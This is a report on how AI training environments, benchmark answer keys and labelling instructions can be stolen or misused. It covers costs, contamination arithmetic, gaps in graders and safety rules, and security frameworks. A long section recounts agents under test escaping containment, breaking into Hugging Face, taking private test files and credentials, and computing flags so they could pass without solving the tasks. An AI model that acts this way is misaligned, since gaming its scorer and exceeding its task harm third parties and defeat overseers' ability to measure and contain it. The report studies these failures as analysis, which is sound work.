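- Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, found 72 per cent for mathematics and 66 per cent for code, using a model with 14 billion weights.
- *History Rhymes* (2025) gives 91 per cent for a mathematics model and 84 per cent for a code model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95 per cent at 32,000 tokens or longer.
- Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49 per cent on a workload with shorter answers and 58 per cent on one with longer reasoning.

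Mercor's server split is consistent with this range. It used 12 servers for rollouts with both models, plus 8 for training the large Qwen model and 4 for training the smaller one.

But a thief doesn't save 70 per cent of the computing. In reinforcement learning the model has to learn from its own recent attempts, and Gholipour and colleagues point out that developers must keep generating new ones as the model changes. A copied environment only removes the rollouts that would have gone to waste on faulty tasks. If *w* is the share of rollout time that the developer would have wasted in this way and *s* is the share of training time that rollouts take, the saving is roughly

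saving = *w* × *s*.

Suppose a developer would have spent a fifth of its rollout time on tasks that teach the model nothing. If rollouts take 70 per cent of training time, copying tasks that have already been tested would save 14 per cent of training time. The saving would be about 10 per cent if rollouts take 49 per cent, and 19 per cent if they take 95 per cent. The savings are useful, but they depend far more on how bad the untested tasks would have been than on the exact rollout share.

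Copied environments may be worth more to Chinese developers. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that rollout speed depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to an AI chip, because the chip has to keep loading the model's weights to produce each token. ChinaTalk says Chinese chips are especially short of this memory. A wasted rollout therefore uses more of what these developers lack than a wasted pre-training step does.

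### A worked cost comparison

No one has published a comparison of the cost of building a set of tasks with the cost of adapting a stolen one, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a developer wants 2,000 working office tasks, so it orders 2,500 and throws away 500 after testing. The prices for tasks and simulated applications come from Barber and Denain. The price of an attempt, $7.50, comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), which assumes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. The other numbers are assumptions made for this example.

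| Item | Developer that builds | Thief that adapts a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | 2,500 at $1,000: $2,500,000 | None |
| Simulated applications | One at $300,000, five at $20,000: $400,000 | None |
| Check by a second expert | Three hours per task at $100 an hour: $750,000 | None |
| Getting the files to run | Included above | Four engineers for two months at $25,000 a month each: $200,000 |
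| Test attempts, 16 per task | 2,500 tasks: $300,000 | 2,000 tasks: $240,000 |
| **Total** | **$3,950,000** | **$440,000** |

The thief doesn't save the whole difference, because some tasks won't suit its model and all of them lose value with age. Let *B* be the cost of building, *A* the cost of adapting, *q* the share of tasks that suit the thief's model, *m* the age of the tasks in months when the thief starts training, and *L* the number of months for which they are useful. If they lose value at a steady rate, the saving is

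saving = *q* × *B* × (1 − *m*/*L*) − *A*.

With three quarters of the tasks usable (*q* = 0.75), this gives:

| Age of the tasks | Useful for 12 months | Useful for 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| New | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 3 months | $1.8 million | $2.2 million |
| 6 months | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |
| 9 months | $0.3 million | $1.4 million |

If the tasks are useful for only a year, the thief saves nothing after about ten months. The saving on new tasks falls to about $1.0 million if each task costs $200, and rises to about $4.4 million if each costs $2,000. Suppliers may include the second expert's check in their price, in which case the table includes that cost twice. A rival also gains less from stealing tasks if it can lawfully buy the same ones from a supplier that has spread its costs over several customers.

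The thief must still pay to train on the tasks. Erdil and colleagues estimate that computing costs $480 per task for one run, with 64 attempts at each task, and $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. Training on the 1,500 usable tasks would therefore cost $720,000 for one run and $3.6 million for five. These are upper estimates for a developer with its own chips, because they use the price customers paid for Grok 4, $15 per million tokens. They also assume attempts five times as long as those Erdil and colleagues saw in August 2025. The three work for Mechanize, which sells environments, and were arguing that developers should pay more for them.

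Copying also saves time, which is harder to price. Kourabi and Patel say that contracts with experts usually last at least three months, whereas a thief can copy the finished files in hours and, in this example, get them working in two months. According to EconoTimes, Forbes reported that ready-made data may shorten the time Chinese developers spend testing training methods. Saving a month or two may be worth more than a few million dollars to a company about to release a model.

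### How quickly tasks lose their value

Mercor's benchmark gives a rough idea of how quickly tasks become outdated. When *APEX-Agents* (2026) appeared in January, the best score among eight models was 24.0 per cent, by Gemini 3 Flash. By the autumn, Mercor listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 per cent. The scores are not strictly comparable, because in September *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) announced changes to the tasks and tools and an end to rewards for non-committal answers. Still, within about nine months the best models went from failing most of the tasks to completing most of them.

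By then, the developer with the strongest model would have little use for such tasks, because its pass rate is above the level, about 70 per cent, at which they stop being worth training on. A developer further behind could still benefit from them, as Qwen solved only 27.29 per cent even after training. A 24-month life may therefore suit a rival with a weaker model better than a 12-month life.

Tasks that are too hard for a rival's weaker model when a leading developer first uses them may suit it a year later. A rival in that position doesn't need to steal the newest tasks, and the developer may no longer be guarding the old ones carefully.

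### Whether the thief has enough computing

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, thinks a shortage of chips is holding China back. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, he said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but Huawei could give him only 16,000, or 8 per cent of that, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Huawei expected to make 750,000 chips in 2026 for all Chinese AI companies, and Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years. If computing power is the main limit, training on stolen tasks would not remove it.

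Other Chinese developers also say they are short of chips, although some may have found more. In November 2025, South China Morning Post's *China's Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips* (2025) quoted a Moonshot executive as saying that the company had trained Kimi K2 Thinking on Nvidia's older H800 chips and was "outnumbered" by American rivals in high-end ones. However, Transformer reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claims that for the later Kimi K3, Moonshot almost certainly used Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand.

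Liang was talking about a whole frontier model, and teaching an existing model one kind of work takes far less computing power. Mercor's run on the large Qwen model used 20 servers. Beam's reinforcement learning run, which covered many subjects, needed about 10,500 processors. A company with 16,000 Huawei chips could manage many runs of Mercor's size, but one run like Beam's might occupy much of its supply. The shortage is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a rival could catch up in everything by stealing a huge number of tasks, but only a weak reason to doubt that a few thousand would make its model better at, say, legal work.

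Chinese developers may also have room to shift computing from pre-training to post-training. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba was using about 5 per cent as much computing to post-train its Qwen models as to pre-train them. At that level, Alibaba could have doubled its post-training computing by moving over a twentieth of what it used for pre-training.

AI developers spend much more on computing than on data. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The periods don't match and the first sum was only under discussion, but environments are probably a small part of the total cost, so a rival that steals them saves only that part.

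Erdil and colleagues describe data and computing as complements, meaning that spending far too little on one wastes much of the money spent on the other. A developer with few chips would gain little from another 100,000 mediocre tasks but a great deal from 2,000 that another company has already shown to work, because it can't run enough rollouts to waste them on bad tasks.

A thief who also takes the records of successful rollouts can avoid much of the computation. Barber and Denain say that developers use such records for supervised fine-tuning, so the model doesn't have to make dozens of its own attempts. One founder told them that developers who are behind tend to prefer this, because a very large reinforcement learning system is hard to build. The records would also help with tasks too hard for the thief's model, since worked examples were one of Surge's two remedies for such tasks. If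 a stronger model produced the records, the thief gets much the same benefit as from distillation, without querying that model.

### Which material is still worth copying

Strong models can now make some of this material, which lowers the value of a copy. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated process that produced 21,336 working tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes in about 30,000 public repositories. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the largest public host of code, to train its V3.2 model. Any developer can run a similar process on the same repositories, so stealing tasks of this kind mostly saves the work of filtering them.

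Mathematics problems are also poor targets. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that they are easy to create and transfer less well to other skills. ChinaTalk expects simple office tasks to become poor targets too, because eventually a developer might as well ask GPT-6 Astra to make good slides, or even a slide environment, instead of buying one.

Automation works less well on tasks that need judgement, as Reflection's many rejected office tasks suggest. Kourabi and Patel say that people still write most rubrics, though they expect models to write more of them. A rubric by an experienced tax lawyer, with the finished memo it describes, is therefore harder to replace than a bug fix from a public repository. This difference will shrink as models get better at tax law.

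Private code keeps its value because a model can invent bugs but can't recreate the ones that a company's engineers met over ten years, or the repairs they made. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquire defunct start-ups just for their private repositories. A developer can use the same code twice, first by turning the recorded repairs into tasks and then by having a model plant new bugs. A thief could do the same, so a stolen repository is worth more than the tasks the owner had already made from it.

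Simulated applications also stay useful longer than the tasks inside them. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI bought hundreds of website replicas and that developers reuse such replicas for later models. When a model has mastered the old tasks in a faithful copy of Slack, a developer can write harder ones for the same copy. A thief can do the same without paying the $300,000 that the replica cost, as long as Slack doesn't change too much.

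The most useful file to steal might be a small one listing the tasks the developer kept, with its model's pass rate on each. A thief could start with the tasks that had already worked once and skip the ones that nobody could get to work, though it would still have to run its own tests because the pass rates come from a different model. Even a developer that had lawfully bought the whole set would want this list.

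## What evaluation data and labelling instructions reveal

A developer's list of the tasks it kept, with its model's pass rate on each, is useful to a rival even without running the tasks. Test questions, answer keys and the instructions that tell contractors how to judge a model's work are useful too. With these files, a rival can train on a test to inflate its own score, see which abilities the developer is working on, adopt its quality rules, or look for weak points in its graders and safety rules. These uses take far less computing than a large reinforcement learning run, so a shortage of chips does little to prevent them.

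### Training on the test

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Contamination happens when the questions or their answers get into a model's training data. This is often accidental, because people post test questions on web pages that developers later collect, but someone with a stolen answer key can add the answers to the training data on purpose.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model can answer 300 of them, or 60 per cent. Twenty-five questions leak with their answers, and the model memorises them. It would have got about 15 of those right anyway, so it gains 10 and scores 62 per cent. If *p* is the honest score and *f* is the share of questions that leaked, then

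observed score = *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

If the model remembers only half of the leaked answers, the gain is half as large. With perfect memory, the formula gives these scores:

| Honest score | 2% of questions leaked | 5% leaked | 20% leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8% | 14.5% | 28.0% |
| 40% | 41.2% | 43.0% | 52.0% |
| 60% | 60.8% | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 90.5% | 92.0% |

A gain of two points is hard to spot because the score of a model that gets 60 per cent would typically vary by about that much between sets of 500 equally difficult questions (√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 2.2 per cent). But two points can be enough to put one model above another on a leaderboard. The gain is largest on hard tests, which developers most like to advertise. A 5 per cent leak would raise an honest score of 10 per cent to about 14.5 per cent. These gains assume that the leaked questions are a random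 sample. A cheat who trains a model only on 25 questions that it gets wrong gains five points.

Training on a test makes a model better only at that test, so customers who choose the model for its score are misled. The developer may also be misled if it trained on the test by accident and mistakes the score for progress. A rival that keeps a stolen test out of training gets something more useful, a good measure of its own model that somebody else paid for.

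Test makers have several ways to keep answers out of training data, but none is fully reliable. Many publish a few sample questions, keep the rest private and run the models themselves. If a model is available only through its developer's servers, however, the test maker has to send the private questions there. The developer could then pay experts to answer them, so the test maker needs a promise that the developer won't keep the questions or train on them.

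Other makers publish the whole test but encrypt the answers, sometimes with the password on the same page. This keeps web-scraping software from collecting the answers as readable text, though it won't stop a person from decrypting them. Makers often add a canary, a unique string that shows up later if a model has trained on the file. A third method is to make people apply for access, state their purpose and agree not to train on the data or pass it on. This works best with applicants who have a reputation or a contract to lose.

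### Reading a rival's plans

If a leaked order shows that a developer has bought 1,500 tasks on insurance claims and 40 on slides, and its current model passes 3 per cent of the insurance tasks, a rival can infer that a coming release will probably be better at insurance claims. The rival could recruit the same kind of experts, or tell insurers how badly the current model does. Evaluation data may reveal a company's priorities better than training data does, because a developer may buy training tasks cheaply in bulk but has less reason to build a careful test of a skill it considers unimportant.

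This kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly, because anyone can test the new model on an insurance claim once it is on sale. An order for ready-made tasks reveals less than an order for custom ones, since the supplier may have sold the same tasks to many other developers. Developers also drop some projects after buying data for them.

### Quality rules and grading set-ups

Labelling instructions turn a general idea of good work into specific rules that hundreds of contractors can apply consistently. For the slide task, they might cover how to grade a deck that has the right total but no source for it, or show two sample decks and explain why one deserves a higher mark. Many of these rules come from earlier disagreements between graders. Reflection didn't realise that its physics questions needed to specify units until AI judges marked the same answer inconsistently. A rival could read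 the resulting rule in a few seconds and avoid the problem.

A rubric's weights and pass mark are harder to guess than its general standards. Anyone can see from a model's answers that its developer prefers short paragraphs, but not that an invented source loses four points when a correct total earns five. If reports of the leak are right, the instructions taken from Mercor would be valuable for this reason. A rule that suits one company's customers may not suit another's, so a rival would still have to test the rules on its own model, but it would start with a detailed draft.

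Grading set-ups, such as which model acts as judge and how many judges vote, are closer to method secrets. OpenAI has treated details of how its agents reason and how long they run as worth protecting, even in test records that contain no training data. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, investigated about 1,300 records of OpenAI's agents working on a cyber test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI allowed it to print only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and had it paraphrase the others to protect intellectual property. OpenAI also removed figures such as the agents' remaining budgets.

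### Weak points in graders and safety rules

If the slide grader looks for invented sources by checking that every link in the deck opens, someone who knows this can attach a real but irrelevant link to an invented number, and the deck will pass. This knowledge benefits those whose work the grader scores, such as a contractor paid according to the score or a rival submitting its model to a leaderboard that uses an AI judge.

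Safety rules have the same weakness. Suppose the instructions tell labellers to reject a fraudulent email if it names a real bank. A criminal who reads them will ask the model for an email with a blank where the bank's name should be. The criminal could also find this gap by trial and error, but unlike reading a stolen document, each attempt would leave a record on the developer's servers and might get the account closed.

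OpenAI and Anthropic already publish the general principles that their models are meant to follow. The sensitive parts of evaluation data and labelling instructions are the rulings on borderline cases and the lists of attacks that worked in testing. An attacker can use a listed attack unchanged until the developer fixes the problem. Keeping the list private gives the developer time to improve the rule, but a developer shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, because a rule that fails as soon as someone reads it will eventually fail anyway.

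### When the questions are dangerous

Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, partly to decide what safeguards it needs before release. To test biological skill realistically, experts have to write down the practical problems that stop people without laboratory experience, along with the solutions. The answer key is then a troubleshooting guide that could help someone make a biological weapon, even if no AI model ever trains on it.

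Evaluators can get round this by asking about related knowledge instead. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, published in 2024, has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security, and leaves out questions considered too sensitive to release. This is a less direct measurement, because a model may do well on background knowledge without being much help in a laboratory. A high score is therefore a warning that further tests are needed.

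In cyber security, the solutions to an evaluation may be dangerous even when the questions are public. *ExploitGym* (2026) is a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine (V8), and in the core of the Linux operating system (the kernel). The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack. A complete set of solutions would therefore be a collection of working attacks, some of which would still succeed on computers without the fixes installed. *ExploitGym* warns that a higher score means stronger attacking ability, and so greater risk, but not necessarily a better model overall.

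Copying such a test can therefore be a form of capability theft. A model that trains on hundreds of working attacks may get better at writing new ones, whereas a model that memorises 25 answers to a history quiz learns only 25 facts. A dishonest developer could also train its model to refuse the questions in a leaked test or answer them badly. The model would then look safer than it is, and the developer might avoid safeguards that the test should have triggered.

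Outsiders need some published information to check a company's safety claims, but publishing everything helps attackers. In February 2026, a group of biosecurity researchers proposed in *Science* that biological data be sorted into five biosecurity data levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, and access would get stricter as data became more useful for teaching an AI system dangerous skills. The proposal deals mainly with experimental results, but the same approach would suit tests. Anyone could read a description of the test and the scores, approved researchers could see sample questions, and the answers would stay on the test maker's computers. Developers would send in their models' responses for marking.

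A scheme like this depends on checking who is asking. In July 2026, some of those asking were AI agents taking a test.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym internally to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to see the models' full ability. Agents running on these models got onto the internet by exploiting flaws in software that OpenAI used to supply them with code packages. Over several days, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's shared models and datasets. The agents shared their discoveries on an improvised message board.

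Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were involved. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its own models were responsible. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. In a short summary with the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026), one of METR's three investigators, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale that month.

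#### How many agents took part

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test. METR counted about 1,200 of them on the message board, and about 700 of those, a little under 60 per cent, took part in the attack. The share was over 90 per cent among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, although some of them took part only briefly. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

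#### What the agents took

The search began on 9 July, when an agent noticed a dataset on Hugging Face that contained records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The dataset's owner had to approve each request for access. Some agents applied for access to restricted datasets, and METR reports that a few got approval. Others used account credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and from 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

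Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. It also read records of searches that customers had made. OpenAI gives more detail in its technical report:

- Agents downloaded a private CyberGym archive of 16 megabytes, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset.
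- They copied a private CyberGym file of 731 megabytes from a user's account.
- An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol read ten protected rows of a dataset used to evaluate models, and another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.
- Agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for several of its internal services.

OpenAI said in July that its models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's "production database". Hugging Face's later reconstruction corrected this, according to *Hugging Face Breach*, a summary by the security company SOC Prime. Network restrictions had kept the agents out of the main database, and they had instead reached a smaller internal one that held the five datasets.

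#### Why they did it

Everyone who investigated the intrusion agrees that the agents were trying to get a passing score. Nobody found signs that they wanted to sell the data or cause damage for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said the agent ran every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

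The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face believed they had come to "steal the test solutions". OpenAI's August article similarly says that "looking up solutions online was a primary driver". METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked "rather than stealing answer keys".

The test's design helps explain the disagreement. Each ExploitGym task hides a flag, a string of characters that a model is supposed to obtain only by breaking into the target program. The benchmark's software calculates the flag from details of the task and a number called a seed. The code was public, and OpenAI had left the seed at its default value, so anyone who read the code could calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. Agents worked this out within four hours of the first message on the board, more than two days before they got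 into Hugging Face's systems. One agent then extracted a real flag from its target, and that flag matched the calculated one.

The agents kept going because the published ExploitGym paper describes a scorer that requires evidence that the model used the intended vulnerability, as well as the correct flag. They reasoned that a calculated flag alone would fail, so they searched Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this evidence, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

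Greenblatt reports that the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Another was to find solutions to specific tasks. The two motives overlap, because a worked solution that used the intended vulnerability would also have satisfied the check that the agents expected. But stealing a solution would help only where one existed, and many of the agents had already concluded that their task was impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI says that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were from that group.

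METR's explanation is therefore the most convincing, and METR had better evidence of the motive because it could see the reasoning behind the actions. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs without access to that reasoning, and it presented its view of the motive as an inference. However, METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. They also relied heavily on AI models to read the records, and they describe those models as often unreliable. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what produced its behaviour.

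OpenAI's article supports part of METR's account. It says that some agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right flag because of their guesses about the scorer, and that this did not raise their scores. If the agents had submitted the calculated flags, their scores would not have measured their ability to solve the tasks. An honest model that solved every task any OpenAI model had ever solved would have scored 78 per cent (700 of 898), while one that calculated the flags could have scored 100 per cent.

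#### What changes when the model is the thief

In this case, the system under test stole the evaluation data, not the rivals, criminals or careless contractors who are usually suspected. A developer can sign an access agreement and intend to keep it, and its model can still break it. The agents themselves also copied private test material to public places.

It is also unclear who should be held responsible. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after its author's experiment got out of control.

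The agents gained no lasting ability from what they took, because a model's weights change during training but not during an evaluation. OpenAI found that in one training run that contributed to the research model, the agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced the habit. In a separate case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package broke into its testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. Training in badly protected environments can therefore make a model more likely to steal test data.

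Records of the July runs may also contain private test material. A developer that trained a model on such records would contaminate its own CyberGym results, even if nobody at the company had opened the stolen files.

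## Why datasets and environments are easier to take than model weights

The two private CyberGym files that OpenAI's agents copied from Hugging Face measured 16 and 731 megabytes, which an ordinary internet connection can send in minutes. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect them. Training and evaluation data also pass through more hands than weights do, and one supplier often holds material for several competing developers. Developers' public security commitments mainly cover weights.

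### Size

The size of a weight file is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one needs. A model with a trillion weights would take up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, a common format. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model could round each weight to half a byte before copying the file, which would shrink it to 500 gigabytes.

For comparison, the 2,000 office tasks and six simulated applications from the earlier cost estimate would total 40 gigabytes, assuming 5 gigabytes for each application's container image and 5 megabytes for each task's folder of documents. The instructions and rubrics alone, at 20 kilobytes per task, would total 40 megabytes.

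Now suppose that the machines holding these files can send only a fixed amount of data to the outside world each day. The time a thief needs is

days = file size ÷ daily limit.

The limits in the table are also assumptions.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 10 GB a day | Time at 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes each | 2,000 GB | 200 days | 20 days |
| Weights at half a byte each | 500 GB | 50 days | 5 days |
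| 2,000 tasks and six applications | 40 GB | 4 days | 10 hours |
| The tasks without the applications | 10 GB | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Instructions and rubrics only | 0.04 GB | 6 minutes | 35 seconds |

An upload limit is practical for weights because a server that runs a model sends out little except text. A token takes about four bytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day allows about 2.5 billion tokens of answers. A developer with more customers would need a higher limit, which would let a thief get the weights out faster.

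For the environment set to take 200 days as well, the limit would have to be 200 megabytes a day. No supplier could work under that limit, because it has to send the customer the same 40 gigabytes. The customer then copies the images to every server that runs rollouts. Large transfers of this material are therefore normal, which makes a stolen copy harder to notice.

A thief can also use an incomplete copy of the tasks, whereas half of a weights file won't run. If the security team catches the thief halfway through copying the task set, the thief still has 1,000 tasks, more than Applied Compute needed to nearly double GLM-4.6's score.

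Some datasets are much larger. If each of 2,000 coding tasks came with its own 2-gigabyte image, the set would be twice the size of the weights. But most of each image would be public software, which a thief could download legally. The private code, problem descriptions and tests might take up 50 megabytes per task, or 100 gigabytes in all, though the thief would have to rebuild the images.

Pre-training text is even larger. At four bytes per token, the 13.7 trillion unique tokens that Reflection used for Beam would fill about 55,000 gigabytes and take 15 years to copy out at 10 gigabytes a day. The size argument therefore applies to post-training and evaluation data but not to pre-training text. A thief also has less reason to want pre-training text, since much of it comes from the public web.

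### How many people hold copies

A lawyer who writes a grading rubric for a tax task has to read the task, but almost nobody has to read a model's weights. Researchers and customers use weights through software that returns only the model's answers. RAND therefore recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. A developer can do this without slowing most of its work, but a supplier cannot produce tasks without giving its experts access to them.

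Suppose each expert writes ten tasks and a second expert checks every one. The 2,000 tasks then pass through about 400 people, before counting the supplier's managers and engineers. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking something in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

For a weight file that 20 people can open, the same calculation gives about 2 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and the ratio between the two results matters more than either one.

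A contractor who leaks ten tasks gives a rival almost nothing to train on, and only a few dozen people may be able to open the whole set. But everyone on the project needs the labelling instructions, so any of the 400 can leak them in full. An upload limit wouldn't stop a contractor from photographing the instructions or remembering much of them.

Intruders can use contractors' accounts too. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes tricking people into giving up passwords, using exposed credentials and finding less secure copies of the same data. All of these get easier with more accounts and copies.

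### One supplier, several developers

A thief who wants the weights of four competing models has to break into four companies. If the chance of success at each is 10 per cent and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting all four is one in 10,000. A thief who breaks into one supplier that works for all four companies could get material belonging to each of them.

Suppliers are also much smaller than their customers. Mercor, which has about 400 full-time employees, lost data in March after attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models.

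Outside testers can be in the same position. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) linked incidents at three competing developers to one testing company. It focused on how well the tests contained the models, but a tester shared by three developers is also an attractive target for theft of private test questions.

The risk from several developers sharing a supplier is limited, because developers divide their orders among suppliers and make some environments themselves. A supplier that sold the same set to five developers has only that one set to steal. It may also never learn which tasks each developer kept or how often the developer's model passed them, in which case a thief would have to get that information from the developer.

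### What security frameworks cover

RAND's study became a common reference for AI security, and it dealt only with weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights. They then defined five security levels (SLs) according to the attackers that each should stop:

- SL1: amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
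- SL2: professional hackers who make opportunistic or moderate efforts.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: ordinary operations by the institutions with the strongest cyber capabilities, mainly those of states.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the same institutions.

In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

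RAND called the secrecy of training data, source code and model architecture (the structure into which the weights fit) important but left it outside the study, because weights combine everything a developer has spent on data, computing and research, and because weights are easier to protect. Few people need a full copy of the weights, whereas developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from companies that sell to others, and so have less control over it. This describes web text better than the custom environments of 2026, which a developer can keep exclusive if it pays enough.

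Some of RAND's measures would still protect data. SL2 includes a review of suppliers' security, and SL3 calls for security in the supply chain to match the developer's own. A developer that applied the SL3 rule to its data suppliers would ask them to withstand organised criminals.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, bases its security recommendations on how dangerous a model is. At several thresholds, such as the ability to help design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that theft of the weights won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For the more dangerous models, it expects this to require roughly SL4. The thresholds set no separate standard for datasets, environments or method secrets. Anthropic lists its training methods among the things it may remove from published risk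 reports, so it does treat them as confidential.

Anthropic (2026) took a similar view in a June proposal for regulation, which lists the unauthorised removal or malicious alteration of weights first in its definition of a critical safety incident.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, is somewhat broader. In the October update, Anthropic aimed to harden its systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise "model weights, model training, etc." By January 2027, it wants central records of all critical development work, with AI checking them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. Such records could reveal an employee copying environments, but not a contractor copying them on a supplier's system. The published goals don't mention suppliers, although Anthropic removes some details from the public version.

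Anthropic has also prototyped its main workflows under extreme security, including cutting them off from outside networks. In May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI comes closest to naming data as something to protect. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists training data as a critical asset alongside model weights and customer data. The company's security programme follows international standards, and outside auditors check it. But the measures for particular assets, such as encryption and approval by several people, concern weights and other model parameters. The framework doesn't mention environments or method secrets. OpenAI screens employees and contractors, but doesn't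 specify whether this includes its data suppliers' workers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, links security controls to the severe harm a model could cause, so a collection of tax tasks would never reach its thresholds for those controls. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

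Since the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access and cut the whole training cluster off from the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). This is meant to contain the models, but it should also make it much harder for a remote thief to take environments from that cluster. It doesn't protect the supplier's copies, which are stored elsewhere.

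The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched security levels to the risk that someone would steal a dangerous model's weights.

#### The European code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their legal duties for the most capable models. Its security rules concentrate on unreleased parameters. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says developers must keep a register of every device and location that stores these parameters and prevent copying to devices they don't manage. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also mentions general measures against network intrusion and insiders, which would help protect any data on the same network.

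The code defines exfiltration as unauthorised access to or transfer of "weights or associated assets". A regulator might read "associated assets" to include the training data, but the glossary doesn't define the phrase.

The focus on weights makes sense because these documents are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a stolen model that can help make a weapon is far more dangerous than a stolen set of slide tasks. A company can also protect its data well through ordinary security and contracts without mentioning it in a safety framework. The focus is harder to justify for dangerous evaluation data, such as the answer key to a test of biological weapons skill, which rules centred on weights may not cover when it is on an evaluator's computer.

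### Who might take the data

An extortion group wants money and doesn't need to train a model. With a supplier's files, it can pressure the supplier, every customer whose material is in them, and contractors whose identity documents it holds. If nobody pays, it can look for a buyer or publish the files. Publishing them ends the group's leverage but makes them available to any developer.

A rival developer can do the most with the files because it already trains models, but it also has the most to lose from a lawsuit and can often buy similar tasks legally. So it is probably less likely to break in than to accept files from a middleman or a new employee without asking much about where they came from.

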